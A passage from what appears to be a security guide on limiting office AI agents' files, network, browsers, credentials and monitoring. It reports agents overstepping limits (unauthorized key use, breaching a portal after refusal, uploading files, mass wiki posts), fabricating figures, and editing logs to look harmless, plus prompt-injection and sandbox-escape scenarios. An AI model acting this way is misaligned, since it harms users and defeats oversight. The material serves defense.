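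OpenAI's disclosures also don't give companies a good figure for how often serious incidents happen in offices. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It found the Medicare breach in a review that covered billions of test and training runs. Serious incidents are therefore probably rare per run.

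### Damage that takes no hacking

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports a case that OpenAI disclosed in September. Someone asked an unreleased model for the names of all lakes above a certain size, and the model worked out the correct answer with a short program. It also had to provide a web citation, so without the user's knowledge, it uploaded its file to the internet and cited that.

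A list of lakes is harmless, but the analyst's agent would be working with supplier contracts. If she asked it to link every figure to a source, it might put a contract online for the same reason. To do that, it would need permission to run code and a way to send data out, but no hacking skill.

Agents can also send unwanted messages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years. Outside researchers made the episode public, and OpenAI then acknowledged not having disclosed it. The company said in a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had historically treated such behavior largely as a research question.

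Agents can also do damage that is harder to notice by reporting false results. Another OpenAI model, asked for earnings figures for a California county, tried to get them by using an exposed access key without authorization. When that failed, it invented the figures and attributed them to the source the user had named. Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra in OpenAI's tests, but the analyst using Astra should still check a few prices against the suppliers' pages before she uses the table.

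In OpenAI's office tests, data leaks and unauthorized transactions were a bigger problem than deleted files, the accident people tend to fear most. With the confirmation policy on, neither Sol nor Astra destroyed anything, but Astra still leaked data at a rate of 4.5% and made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 4.3% in tasks designed to provoke such mistakes. Backups would not help with either, since a company can't use them to take back a contract that its agent has sent to a stranger.

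## Limiting files, commands and network traffic

An agent can send a contract to a stranger only if it can open the contract and has a way to send it. A company can restrict both, with limits that still hold when the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents* calls such limits hard defenses and includes removing an email tool that the agent doesn't need as an example. Filters for prompt injection are soft defenses, because they catch most attacks but not all. Instructions are also soft defenses, since agents have deleted databases after developers told them not to.

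It helps to start with the files, because what the agent can read determines how much a leak could cost.

### Choosing the files

The security team first asks the analyst which files the review needs. Suppose her project folder holds 400 files and she needs 26 of them: 24 supplier contracts, last year's cost spreadsheet and a list of suppliers. Connecting the whole folder would be quicker, but it would expose 374 files that the review doesn't need.

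She copies the 26 files into a new folder and gives the agent access to that folder only. If the agent damages a copy, the original survives. The team could restrict access further by having her copy out only the agreed prices from the contracts, but that might take as long as the review itself.

The agent has to read the contracts but must not change them, so it needs write access only to a subfolder for its results. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can enforce this. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature that lets a company mark each folder or file as "read", "write" or "deny". A specific rule overrides a broader one, so the contracts can be readable and the results subfolder writable. A specific rule can also reopen a subfolder inside a denied folder, so the team has to check all the rules together.

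Marking the contracts read-only in Windows is weaker protection, because if the agent runs commands from the analyst's account, it can usually remove any mark she could.

Read-only access stops an agent from deleting or overwriting files but not from leaking them, and security advisers disagree about how safe that makes it. Unit 42 considers a read-only agent a significantly lower threat than one that can write. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, warns against treating read-only as the safe setting, because the agent can still leak what it reads through a web request. Even a page request that looks harmless can trigger a confirmation or a password reset on the site that receives it.

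Before giving the agent access to the folder, the team should also search it for keys and passwords. Codex administrators can block the agent from reading the folder that holds SSH keys, or any file ending in ".env", where programmers often store credentials. A finance department is more likely to keep its passwords in a spreadsheet, which neither rule would block. The folder has only 26 files, so someone can check them all.

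Keeping credentials out of the agent's environment is safer still. According to Clinton, in Cowork's cloud design a proxy (a program that relays traffic) adds the login token for a connected service to each request, so the agent's machine never holds the token.

### Deciding whether commands may run

The agent could compare prices by reading the files, though a short script is less likely to make arithmetic mistakes. But scripts run with all of the analyst's permissions unless something confines them, so the team has to choose between disabling commands, requiring approval for them, and allowing them inside a sandbox.

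Codex administrators can forbid particular commands or require a person to approve them. These rules help prevent accidents, but they match the words at the start of a command, so a rule against "rm", which deletes files on Macs and Linux, doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same files.

Approval prompts have a similar weakness, because a person who sees dozens a day may stop reading them. Codex can pass them to auto-review, the AI reviewer whose rejections Astra obeyed in OpenAI's tests, but auto-review examines only actions that need approval. Actions the sandbox permits run without review, so a more permissive sandbox means fewer actions are checked. The analyst's best choice is probably to let scripts run freely in a sandbox that contains only her 26 files.

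### Blocking outgoing traffic

The NCSC's August advice grades network access in four levels, which Heaton recommends as a quick check on any agent:

| Level | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations |
| 3 | Only the AI model's own service |
| 4 | Nothing outside, with the model running inside the sandbox |

The NCSC's default is to deny every connection and then allow what the task requires. A company can't reach level 4 with Astra or Claude because they run on their providers' servers. It would need a model it could download. Level 3 is enough for comparing contracts with a finished price list, but collecting prices from supplier websites requires level 2.

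OpenAI similarly limits the agents its own staff use. Its *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

An egress allowlist limits the agent to destinations the company has approved, but an attacker may still be able to receive stolen data at one of them, because many trusted sites accept uploads from anyone. If the list includes a file-sharing service, an attacker can open an account there and plant instructions for the agent to upload data to it. Clinton calls the allowlist the strongest control against prompt injection, but he goes too far in reasoning that it leaves an attacker nowhere to receive the data. OpenAI's sample Codex profile allows every subdomain of github.com, where anyone can register. The analyst doesn't need that access, though a programmer may.

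Her supplier websites create another gap. If an attacker has taken over one of them, they could plant instructions there telling the agent to request a page on the same site with contract terms in the web address. The request would be allowed because the site is an approved destination, and the attacker could read the terms in the site's logs. For each destination on the list, the team should ask who could receive data there, as well as whether the site is reputable.

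The team also has to enforce the list somewhere the agent can't change it. Cowork's cloud sessions send all traffic from the sandbox through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure. Codex can filter the traffic of the commands it runs, but according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, an attacker who controls the address records for an approved domain may be able to redirect that traffic to a machine inside the company. Codex checks for this but can't rule it out, so OpenAI recommends adding controls on outbound traffic at a lower layer if such an attack is a concern.

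### Keeping copies for recovery

OpenAI advises companies to define the limit, any required approval and a recovery path for each important boundary. For Codex, it recommends version control, which records changes to files. Programmers can save a version before the agent starts and return to it if the work goes wrong. In its default sandbox, Codex can edit a project's files but not the folder that stores their history, so a bad script can't easily destroy the saved versions.

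Finance folders rarely have version control, but snapshots or a file service's version history can also restore earlier versions of a file. The copies must be stored where the agent can't change or delete them, and kept long enough for someone to notice an error. A wrong price may go unnoticed until the end of the quarter, and a service that keeps old versions for 30 days may have deleted the correct spreadsheet by then. The team should restore one file as a test before the agent starts.

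### Four places to run the agent

How well the limits hold depends on where the agent runs.

| Place | What it stops | Cost in usefulness | How much depends on resisting a skilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's normal account | Only what the company's systems already deny her | Almost none | Little for files she can open, since reaching them takes no hacking; a great deal for anything beyond her account |
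| An operating-system sandbox on her laptop | Access to files and destinations outside the rules | Some work stops for approval | A great deal, because the agent and her other files share an operating system |
| A virtual machine or separate device | Access to the laptop's files, except shared folders | Setup, copying files, no direct use of her applications | A moderate amount, if the network is also restricted |
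| A remote temporary machine | Direct access to the laptop and company network | Uploading files, and trusting the provider with them | Least for the company's own systems, unless a bridge connects the machine to her laptop |

The rating matters most for the operating-system sandbox. Codex uses the sandboxing features of macOS, Linux and Windows, which is convenient because the agent can work on files where they are. But every program on a laptop relies on the same kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw there could expose everything. Astra took full control of a hardened operating system in OpenAI's testing, so a sandbox that was adequate for a model rated High may not contain one rated Critical.

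A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that took control of it would still need a flaw in the virtualization software to reach the laptop it runs on. If the virtual machine could connect to the company's file servers, the agent might reach those without such a flaw. A separate laptop on the office network has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated computing such as virtual machines, outgoing traffic only to approved addresses, and separate environments for users who must not share data.

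An agent that escapes a remote temporary machine ends up in the provider's infrastructure instead of the analyst's network. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages. It can download software during setup. OpenAI then removes any stored secrets before the agent starts work, and internet access is off by default while it works. Cowork's cloud version is less isolated because the desktop app connects it to local files and the screen.

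The NCSC's advice favors the more isolated options. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, and Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* both report that the agency wants agents always to run in a sandbox, though Infosecurity Magazine tied the agency's recommendation of robust sandboxes to higher-risk deployments. Turner adds that the NCSC considers an isolated, disconnected environment the most robust option for particularly high-risk work, with tools and information downloaded in advance. The agency also grades how isolated the computer itself is, from running the agent alongside other work with no separation to running it on dedicated hardware.

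The NCSC wrote the advice mainly for organizations that build environments for highly autonomous agents, and it plans to replace it with formal guidance. It warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the boundary meant to contain them, which also applies to offices. It recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that each layer is configured correctly.

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench gives a rough idea of how much extra layers of containment help. When told to break out, Astra beat 45% of the containment programs and GPT-5.6 Sol beat 5%. If layers failed independently at those rates, Astra would get through two layers about 20% of the time and three about 9% of the time, and the company would need four to contain Astra as well as one contains Sol. Real layers don't fail independently, because a trick that beats one may beat another of the same kind. A virtual machine with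 a network filter outside it is therefore better than two similar sandboxes.

### What Codex and Claude products enforce

Codex starts with fairly strict limits on a user's computer. Commands have no network access, and the agent can write only to its workspace, which is the current folder plus temporary folders. It has to ask before exceeding these limits. For folders without version control, OpenAI recommends starting in read-only mode. Web searches use a stored index that OpenAI maintains, so the agent sees fewer live pages where someone might have planted instructions. Some results may therefore be out of date, which would be a drawback for an analyst comparing current prices.

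A user can loosen these limits unless an administrator prevents it. The loosest setting, full access, removes the sandbox. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide, explains that users of the ChatGPT desktop app must enable full access in the settings before they can select it. Turning on network access for commands is also risky, because Codex then allows unrestricted connections unless someone has separately set up its network filter.

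OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes two kinds of company settings for Codex. Users can't override "requirements", but they can change "managed defaults" during a session, and Codex restores the defaults only at the next launch. Administrators can use requirements to rule out full access, deny access to particular files, restrict web search to the stored index, and disable browser and computer use. If they set the network restriction as a managed default instead, users can change it during a session.

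The requirements also have gaps. Codex can download them from OpenAI's servers, but if the download fails and the laptop has no valid saved copy, Codex starts without them. An administrator can reduce this risk by also installing a requirements file on each laptop. On Windows, the rules for denied files apply to Codex's own file tools but not to shell commands, so an agent that can't open the payroll file directly might still display it with a command.

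Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on a computer, however Codex was configured. The newer permission profiles, which also apply to commands, may have fixed this. But they are still in beta, and Codex usually ignores them if any configuration file it loads contains an older sandbox setting. The team should test the limits on one of its own laptops by placing a harmless file outside the permitted folder and asking the agent to read it, first with its file tool and then with a command.

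In Cowork's cloud version, the sandbox can reach only approved destinations. Cowork also lets administrators decide which connectors (links to services such as email) each group of employees may use, and which actions each connector allows. They might let the agent draft an email but not send it. Each employee decides whether to connect her own account and which local folders to connect, so the analyst should connect only the folder of copies.

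Clinton notes that removing an action from a connector doesn't remove other ways to do it. An agent barred from deleting a production system through a connector might still delete it through an engineer's browser. Browser and computer use reach the local machine directly through the desktop app, so the team shouldn't assume that the sandbox's proxy filters that traffic.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has its own operating-system sandbox for files and network traffic, but Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reported that users had to switch it on themselves. PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* lists a setting that lets administrators stop users and projects from defining their own rules about what to allow, ask about or deny. A company that has approved Cowork should therefore review Claude Code separately, even though both run Claude models.

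### How the limits fail

Four mistakes are easy to make, and some of them look like success at first.

| Mistake | How it may appear | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The folder is too broad | The agent's cost summary mentions a colleague's salary | Copy only the listed files into a new folder |
| The folder syncs to a shared drive | Colleagues find changed or missing files, or a document from outside appears in the agent's folder | Move the agent's copies to a folder that doesn't sync |
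| A file contains a credential | The agent returns figures from a system that nobody connected to it | Replace the credential, then remove it from the file |
| An approved destination accepts uploads | Nothing looks wrong, except perhaps an unusually large transfer in the network logs | Remove the site, or move the private files to a session without internet access |

The upload is the hardest to notice, because the agent has broken no technical rule. If the analyst asks for prices and gets a complete table, she may be pleased that it includes prices from behind a login, without realizing that the agent got them using a password from an old spreadsheet. Deleting the password from the spreadsheet isn't enough by then, because the agent has already read it and may have copied it elsewhere.

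### The analyst's folder

The analyst's request combines two jobs that need different access. Collecting prices requires only the internet, while comparing them requires the contracts and can be done offline. The team can approve the jobs as separate sessions with no shared folder or memory.

For the collection job, the agent gets the list of suppliers, a set of approved websites and an empty folder for its results. It runs on a temporary remote machine with no connection to her laptop. If an attacker hijacks the agent through a supplier's page, they can learn who the company buys from and falsify the prices, but they can't reach any contracts.

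The analyst reviews the price table and copies it into the folder for the comparison job, which now holds 27 files. The agent can read all of them, write only to the results subfolder and run scripts. Its only outside connection is to the model's service. The files may still contain planted instructions, since suppliers wrote some of the contracts and the prices came from the web. Those instructions could lead the agent to distort the comparison, but it couldn't send the contracts to an attacker unless it first got past these restrictions.

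With Astra, the comparison should also run on a remote machine with internet access turned off, or in a virtual machine that can't reach the company's network. In a sandbox on the laptop, only one operating system would protect every file the analyst can open from a model that is very capable at hacking. The remote machine adds less exposure than it might seem, because the agent has to send the contracts' text to OpenAI's model wherever it runs.

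This arrangement is less convenient for the analyst, who has to move a file by hand. If a price is missing, she has to run the collection job again because the agent can't look it up during the comparison. Some suppliers also show their prices only to customers who log in, and a list of approved websites doesn't limit what an agent can do on a site once it is signed in as her.

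## Limiting the browser, logins and credentials

The folder for the analyst's comparison job holds 27 files, so the security team can list what a leak could contain, but it can't make such a list for a browser session. Once the analyst signs in to a supplier's website, the agent can do whatever she could do there, which might include placing an order, changing a delivery address or adding another user. Her everyday browser is probably signed in to dozens of accounts, some in systems far more sensitive than a supplier's shop.

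Harm done through a session is also harder to undo. The company can restore a spreadsheet from a snapshot, but it has no snapshot of a supplier's order system or a stranger's inbox. In ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says attackers who hijacked an agent with access to someone's Gmail could copy messages and create forwarding rules without stealing the password. A forwarding rule would keep sending them mail after the agent had stopped.

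The identity company Okta points out that an agent in a signed-in browser presents valid tokens, so its actions look normal to the systems that receive them. Okta sells products that address this problem, but its point is sound. A supplier that gets an odd order from the analyst's account has little reason to suspect that software placed it.

### Four levels of browser access

| Browser access | What the agent can do | What the company exposes | Tasks that need it |
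|---|---|---|---|
| None | Work with material that someone has already collected | Nothing through a browser | Comparing contracts with a finished price table |
| Signed-out browser, named sites only | Read public pages and fill in public forms | The data in the task, such as the supplier list | Collecting public prices |
| Separate profile with a few limited accounts | Read and act on those sites within each account's rights | Whatever those accounts can see or change | Collecting prices that only customers can see |
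| The employee's everyday browser | Anything she can do on any site where she is signed in | Email, banking, payroll and whatever else is open | Work in an internal system that offers no connector and no limited account |

Most requests for "browser access" need only the second level. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* makes a similar point, that many web tasks need a browser but not the user's own. The fourth level suits work on a page the employee already has open. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* gives internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as examples.

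A separate browser can easily end up with the same logins as the everyday one. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains that when the browser first opens, it offers to import the user's logins from another browser. Every site in the list starts selected. The list labels banking and email sites and puts them first, but an employee who clicks through without reading gives the agent nearly all her sessions. On Windows the import works only from Firefox, so the risk is greater on Macs. An owner (Anthropic's term for the top administrator) can turn the import off, and most companies should.

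Cowork lets each user choose a preferred browser, either Chrome or the built-in one, but if that browser isn't available during a task, the agent tells the user and continues in the other. A company that wants to keep agents out of employees' own Chrome should therefore disable the Chrome extension instead of relying on the preference. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, both the extension and the built-in browser are on by default for Enterprise customers, so employees may already be able to use them while the security team is still reviewing them.

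Vendors also add abilities after a team has approved a product. At launch, OpenAI's cloud browser worked only on public pages and accepted no passwords. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI added a sign-in form on August 25, 2026. A company that had approved a signed-out browser then had one that accepted employees' logins. OpenAI advises companies to treat a new action in an agent's tools as a security change and to block it until someone has reviewed it.

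### Whose account the agent uses

An agent can sign in with an employee's account or with its own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to be a "distinct principal", with an identity and cryptographic keys that no person or other agent shares. The company can then revoke the agent's access without locking out an employee.

A distinct account doesn't help much if its rights are broad. The agencies describe a company that gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action.

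Who is accountable also depends on which kind of account the agent uses. In Clinton's view, an employee who runs an agent under her own login is accountable for what it does. No one operates a service account directly, so the company has to name an owner. OpenAI recommends recording an owner for every deployment, along with the agent's purpose and everything it can access.

Clinton's rule is fair for actions that the analyst requested or could have seen. It is harder to defend if the agent followed hidden instructions on a supplier's page, using a session that the security team had approved. OpenAI's guide puts responsibility on the person or organization that deployed the agent, which would include the security team. The company should decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong, because an analyst who expects to be blamed may be slow to report a strange order.

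The agent's credentials should expire, whichever account it uses. OpenAI describes a system in which starting a task creates a token that records who asked for the work, which agent is doing it and what the agent may do. The agent's software exchanges this token for a narrower one that soon expires and allows only one action on one resource. An attacker who steals the narrower token can use it only briefly and only for that action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say each high-impact action should also require a fresh credential.

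This works for a company's own systems and for large cloud services. A supplier's website is more likely to require a username and password and then keep the user signed in. The company can still keep the password from the agent with a credential broker, a separate program that holds secrets and enters them when needed. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes one, the password manager 1Password. When the agent reaches a login page, it requests the login from 1Password, which shows the user the requested item and, if she approves, fills it in directly. The agent never sees the password or the one-time code, so it can't leak them or try them on another site.

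OpenAI's cloud browser gets a similar result by having the user type the password into a sign-in form herself. According to MacStories, a second model first checks the request for signs of phishing.

But neither method limits what the agent can do once it's logged in. An attacker who hijacks the agent after login doesn't need the password to place an order. 1Password for Claude also requires the Chrome extension, which normally works with all of the user's open logins. To use 1Password without exposing those logins, the analyst would need a separate Chrome profile that holds only the accounts for the task. She would also need a Mac, because the integration doesn't yet run on Windows.

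### Which actions need approval

A person should approve actions that affect other people or are hard to reverse, such as sending messages, making payments, deleting records and changing permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, and warn against leaving that decision to the agent.

Vendors have left some of these limits to the agent itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained its first general-purpose agent to ask the user before actions such as buying something or sending an email. The agent asked in 91% of the relevant cases, which OpenAI considered an underestimate, and in every test that involved a payment or a change to permissions. Those are good results for a model that is now old. However, the tests measured how often the agent failed to ask by mistake,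 and a hijacked agent might not ask.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that always need the user's permission, such as granting another program access to an account. It also lists actions that the agent may never take, including purchases, account creation, permanent deletion and following instructions from emails or web pages. Anthropic's own prompt injection tests show that its models occasionally follow such instructions, so a security team shouldn't assume that software blocks every action on the second list.

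Approval is a useful check only if the reviewer can tell what the action will do. OpenAI says reviewers should see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. "Submit form on supplier's website?" gives the analyst almost nothing to judge, while "Order 400 units for $12,000, delivered to a new address" lets her spot the problem at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative kind it examined.

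*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, so even a clear prompt may leave it out. Suppose the agent asks to email a supplier a request to match a price of $31 per unit. The message looks routine unless the analyst remembers that the $31 comes from a competitor's confidential contract.

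### Why people approve without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the habit of approving prompts without reading them "approval fatigue." Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. By itself, this figure is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the prompts were probably for safe commands.

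An experiment in the same announcement is much stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

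Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Adding a tired person after the automated check would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only the few doubtful cases might do better, but the study didn't test this. Anthropic was promoting auto mode. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so people may be more careful at work, but they would have to be several times more careful to match the automated check.

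The testers were reviewing programming commands, which an analyst would rarely see. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent that handled email, purchases and files. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

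Setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection. About 60% of excessive actions went through in that group, compared with roughly 40% when people had to approve each action and 46% with the automated reviewer. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they then approved excessive actions when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

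Fatigue probably doesn't explain this result, since the group that did better saw more prompts (18 each, compared with about 11 for the group with rules). People may simply find it hard to refuse an agent in the middle of a task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

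When permission prompts become too frequent, some people turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they may have little control over.

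People seem to read plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about the approach rather than safety, but they show that users were paying attention. The older version of Claude's Chrome side panel let users approve a plan that named the websites the agent would visit. The newer Cowork version doesn't have this step. It defaults to auto mode, and its manual mode asks before each action.

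### Removing an action instead of asking about it

An action that the agent can't take needs no approval, so a tired user can't approve it by mistake. For an agent that handles email and also reads the web, Clinton removes the send action by default. The analyst then sends each draft herself, with the text in front of her.

Browsers make this harder because they have no separate tool for each action. The agent uses the same click to open a price list, confirm an order or send a message from webmail.

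The most reliable way to block an action on a website is to limit the account's permissions. If the supplier lets the analyst's company create a user who can view prices but not order, the supplier's system will reject any order the agent tries to place. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment or on anyone reading a prompt.

### The dispute over blocking AI browsers

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised in a report that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in Alger (2025), *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, the risks Gartner listed included prompt injection, stolen credentials, mistaken purchases, and employees having the browser complete their security training. These risks are unrelated to a model's hacking skill.

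Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called the ban futile because the technology had already spread through companies. This argument is weak where a company controls what employees can install, since it can block Comet or ChatGPT Atlas like any other program. It is stronger when an agent arrives as a new feature of a browser the company already uses.

Gartner doesn't appear to have withdrawn the advice, but one of its analysts, Dennis Xu, said in January that it was meant to be temporary. In Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, he recommended blocking the browsers for now and running pilots once they become more secure. The pilots should involve employees who understand AI well and be limited to low-risk tasks without sensitive data. He also thought that if Microsoft Edge gained more agent features, it could be an attractive choice for companies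 that already trust Microsoft with their data.

OpenAI gave similar advice about Atlas. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* still described the browser as a beta for business customers and advised against using it with regulated, confidential or production data. Atlas produced no audit logs for administrators and had no site restrictions of its own. It was off by default for Enterprise customers but on by default for those with the smaller Business plan.

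Other products now have better controls. Administrators can use a single list of permitted sites to restrict both Claude's Chrome extension and Cowork's built-in browser. Enterprise customers can also choose which roles get the extension. Anthropic suggests starting with a small group and a short list of trusted sites, which is close to the pilot Xu had in mind. It also strongly advises against using either tool for financial accounts or other people's personal data, so even with these controls the analyst's agent should not have access to bank accounts or payroll.

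OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no request goes out to a live website. Lockdown Mode also turns off agent mode, and administrators choose which connected apps, and which actions within them, remain available. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* reports that OpenAI still doesn't guarantee that the mode will prevent data leaks.

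Lockdown Mode is a sensible setting for an executive who handles secrets, but it doesn't show that agents can browse safely, because it stops them from browsing live sites. OpenAI and Gartner agree on that point. Gartner's advice is still right about the fourth level of access, where the agent gets an everyday browser with many logins. The advice is too broad for a signed-out browser that can open only named sites and runs on a machine with no private files, because anyone who hijacked that browser would find little to steal.

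### The analyst's supplier websites

Suppose 15 of the analyst's 24 suppliers publish their prices and the other 9 show them only to customers. The public sites need no login, so the agent can collect those prices in a signed-out browser on the remote machine the team has already chosen. Lockdown Mode wouldn't suit this job because the analyst needs current prices.

For the other nine, the analyst should ask whether the suppliers can send her a price list. If they can't, she should ask whether they offer a view-only account. Suppose six do, and the other three offer only accounts that can also place orders. She signs in to those three and copies the prices herself.

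The agent can use the six view-only accounts in a separate profile, but it shouldn't be signed in to all of them at once. The suppliers compete, so each would like to know the others' prices. If instructions on one supplier's page hijacked the agent, it could copy a rival's prices from another tab into a form on that supplier's site. The list of approved sites wouldn't stop this, because both sites are on it. The analyst can prevent it by running a separate job for each supplier, with one approved site, one login and an empty results folder.

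The model's cyber rating matters here, unlike for the public pages, because the supplier's website enforces the view-only limit and the analyst's company can't inspect how well it does so. OpenAI's agent got into the Australian Medicare portal through a flaw after the portal had refused its requests. A model as skilled as Astra could plausibly find a similar flaw in a small supplier's shop while signed in as a customer. If the team doubts that a supplier's site would withstand a determined attempt, it should keep the agent signed out there.

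Running six separate jobs to collect six price lists is a lot of work. If the analyst does this review once a year, she might as well collect all nine lists herself. If she does it every week, the limited accounts are worth setting up, and she should also sign out of each site when its job ends, because Cowork's built-in browser remembers logins and makes them available to later tasks on the same computer.

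## Monitoring an agent and stopping it

If the analyst forgets to sign out of a supplier's website, a later task on her computer can use that login. The limits on her files and commands wouldn't prevent this. The security team would learn of it only from telemetry, the records of what an agent did, under whose identity and with what result. The team also needs a way to act on those records. In its August advice, the NCSC asked organizations to log and monitor their agents and to keep an emergency shutdown so they can "pull the plug", according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

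### What to record

OpenAI's guide for businesses lists the minimum information a company should collect about each action an agent takes. The table gives that information for an invented event in which the analyst's agent tries to open an unapproved website while collecting prices.

| What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Who started the task | The analyst, from her company account |
| Which agent acted, and on what task | Price-collection agent, "collect public prices" |
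| The tool and the destination | Browser, a price-comparison website |
| The rule that applied, and any approval | Site not on the approved list; nobody approved an exception |
| The result | Blocked, no data sent |
| A link to other security records | A session number that also appears in the network filter's log |

If the log doesn't include the result of each action, an investigator can't tell a blocked attempt from a completed leak. Blocked attempts are still worth recording because agents sometimes try to get around a block. Several refusals followed by a success could mean that the analyst's agent found a way to do so.

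### Where the records come from

A company can collect these records in three places. The first is an access gateway, a checkpoint that requests pass through on their way to a company system. The second is the laptop's security software, which monitors the programs running there. The third is the harness, which can record each tool the model calls. OpenAI's guide describes what each contributes. The gaps in the records depend on where the analyst's jobs run.

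| Source | What it can show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access gateway | The action the agent attempted, and with what authority | Anything that doesn't pass through it, such as an edit to a local file |
| Laptop security software | The condition of the laptop and the agent's program at the time | The price collection, which runs on a remote machine |
| Harness | The purpose of the action, the credentials used, and why an automated reviewer allowed it | What a script does after the harness starts it |

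In a demonstration by Mitiga, a security company, hidden instructions in a set of program files led a coding agent to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside machine in less than two minutes. The laptop's software may detect little of such an attack, because the agent used only trusted tools under the victim's own identity and its activity looked much like a programmer's normal work. Mitiga sells products for detecting these attacks, but its result is to be expected when an agent inherits its user's permissions.

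A separate identity makes an agent's activity much easier to pick out. The analyst may open hundreds of files in a month, so one more attracts no attention. Her comparison agent needs only one folder, so the team can set an alert for any attempt to read outside it. Cunningham (2026), who works for the security company Darktrace, notes that the NCSC recommends both monitoring agents and giving them distinct identities.

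An agent with its own account and a short list of permitted files should be easier to monitor than an employee, because almost anything unusual it does is a reason to investigate. Clinton writes that an agent that drifts from its user's intent is "indistinguishable from an insider attack", which may be true of an agent that shares an employee's account and all her access.

The team also has to protect the records from the agent. The UK's AISI reports that in its July incident, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its malicious code. The team should therefore move each record out of the agent's environment as soon as possible, to a system where the agent has no account.

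### Darktrace's simulated company

Darktrace has also studied agents in a simulated corporate environment. IT Brew's *How can IT pros keep agents from going rogue?* reports that the agents used traditional hacking techniques to reach an objective, with no attacker present and without explicit instructions to do so. The simulation resembles an office more than a hacking exercise does, but it shows only that agents can behave this way, not how often they would at work.

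If the agents couldn't have reached the objective by permitted means, the setup encouraged them to cheat, as impossible tasks probably did before the Hugging Face breach. Darktrace also sells software that detects unusual behavior on company networks, so it benefits when customers worry about agents. Phil Harris, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told IT Brew that Darktrace's research contained nothing "expressly remarkable", though most of his remarks concerned a separate study.

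In that other study, Darktrace found that attackers could manipulate a harness so that the agent treated its work as part of an authorized security test. Harris pointed out that an attacker would first need access to the stored data. He suggested asking vendors whether their harness trusts its saved conversation history, and if so, why. An altered history could also mislead investigators about why an agent acted.

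A practical lesson from the simulated company is that a company's existing alerts for human intruders may catch some of what an agent does, if the agent uses traditional techniques and nobody has exempted its account as trusted software.

### What Cowork exports

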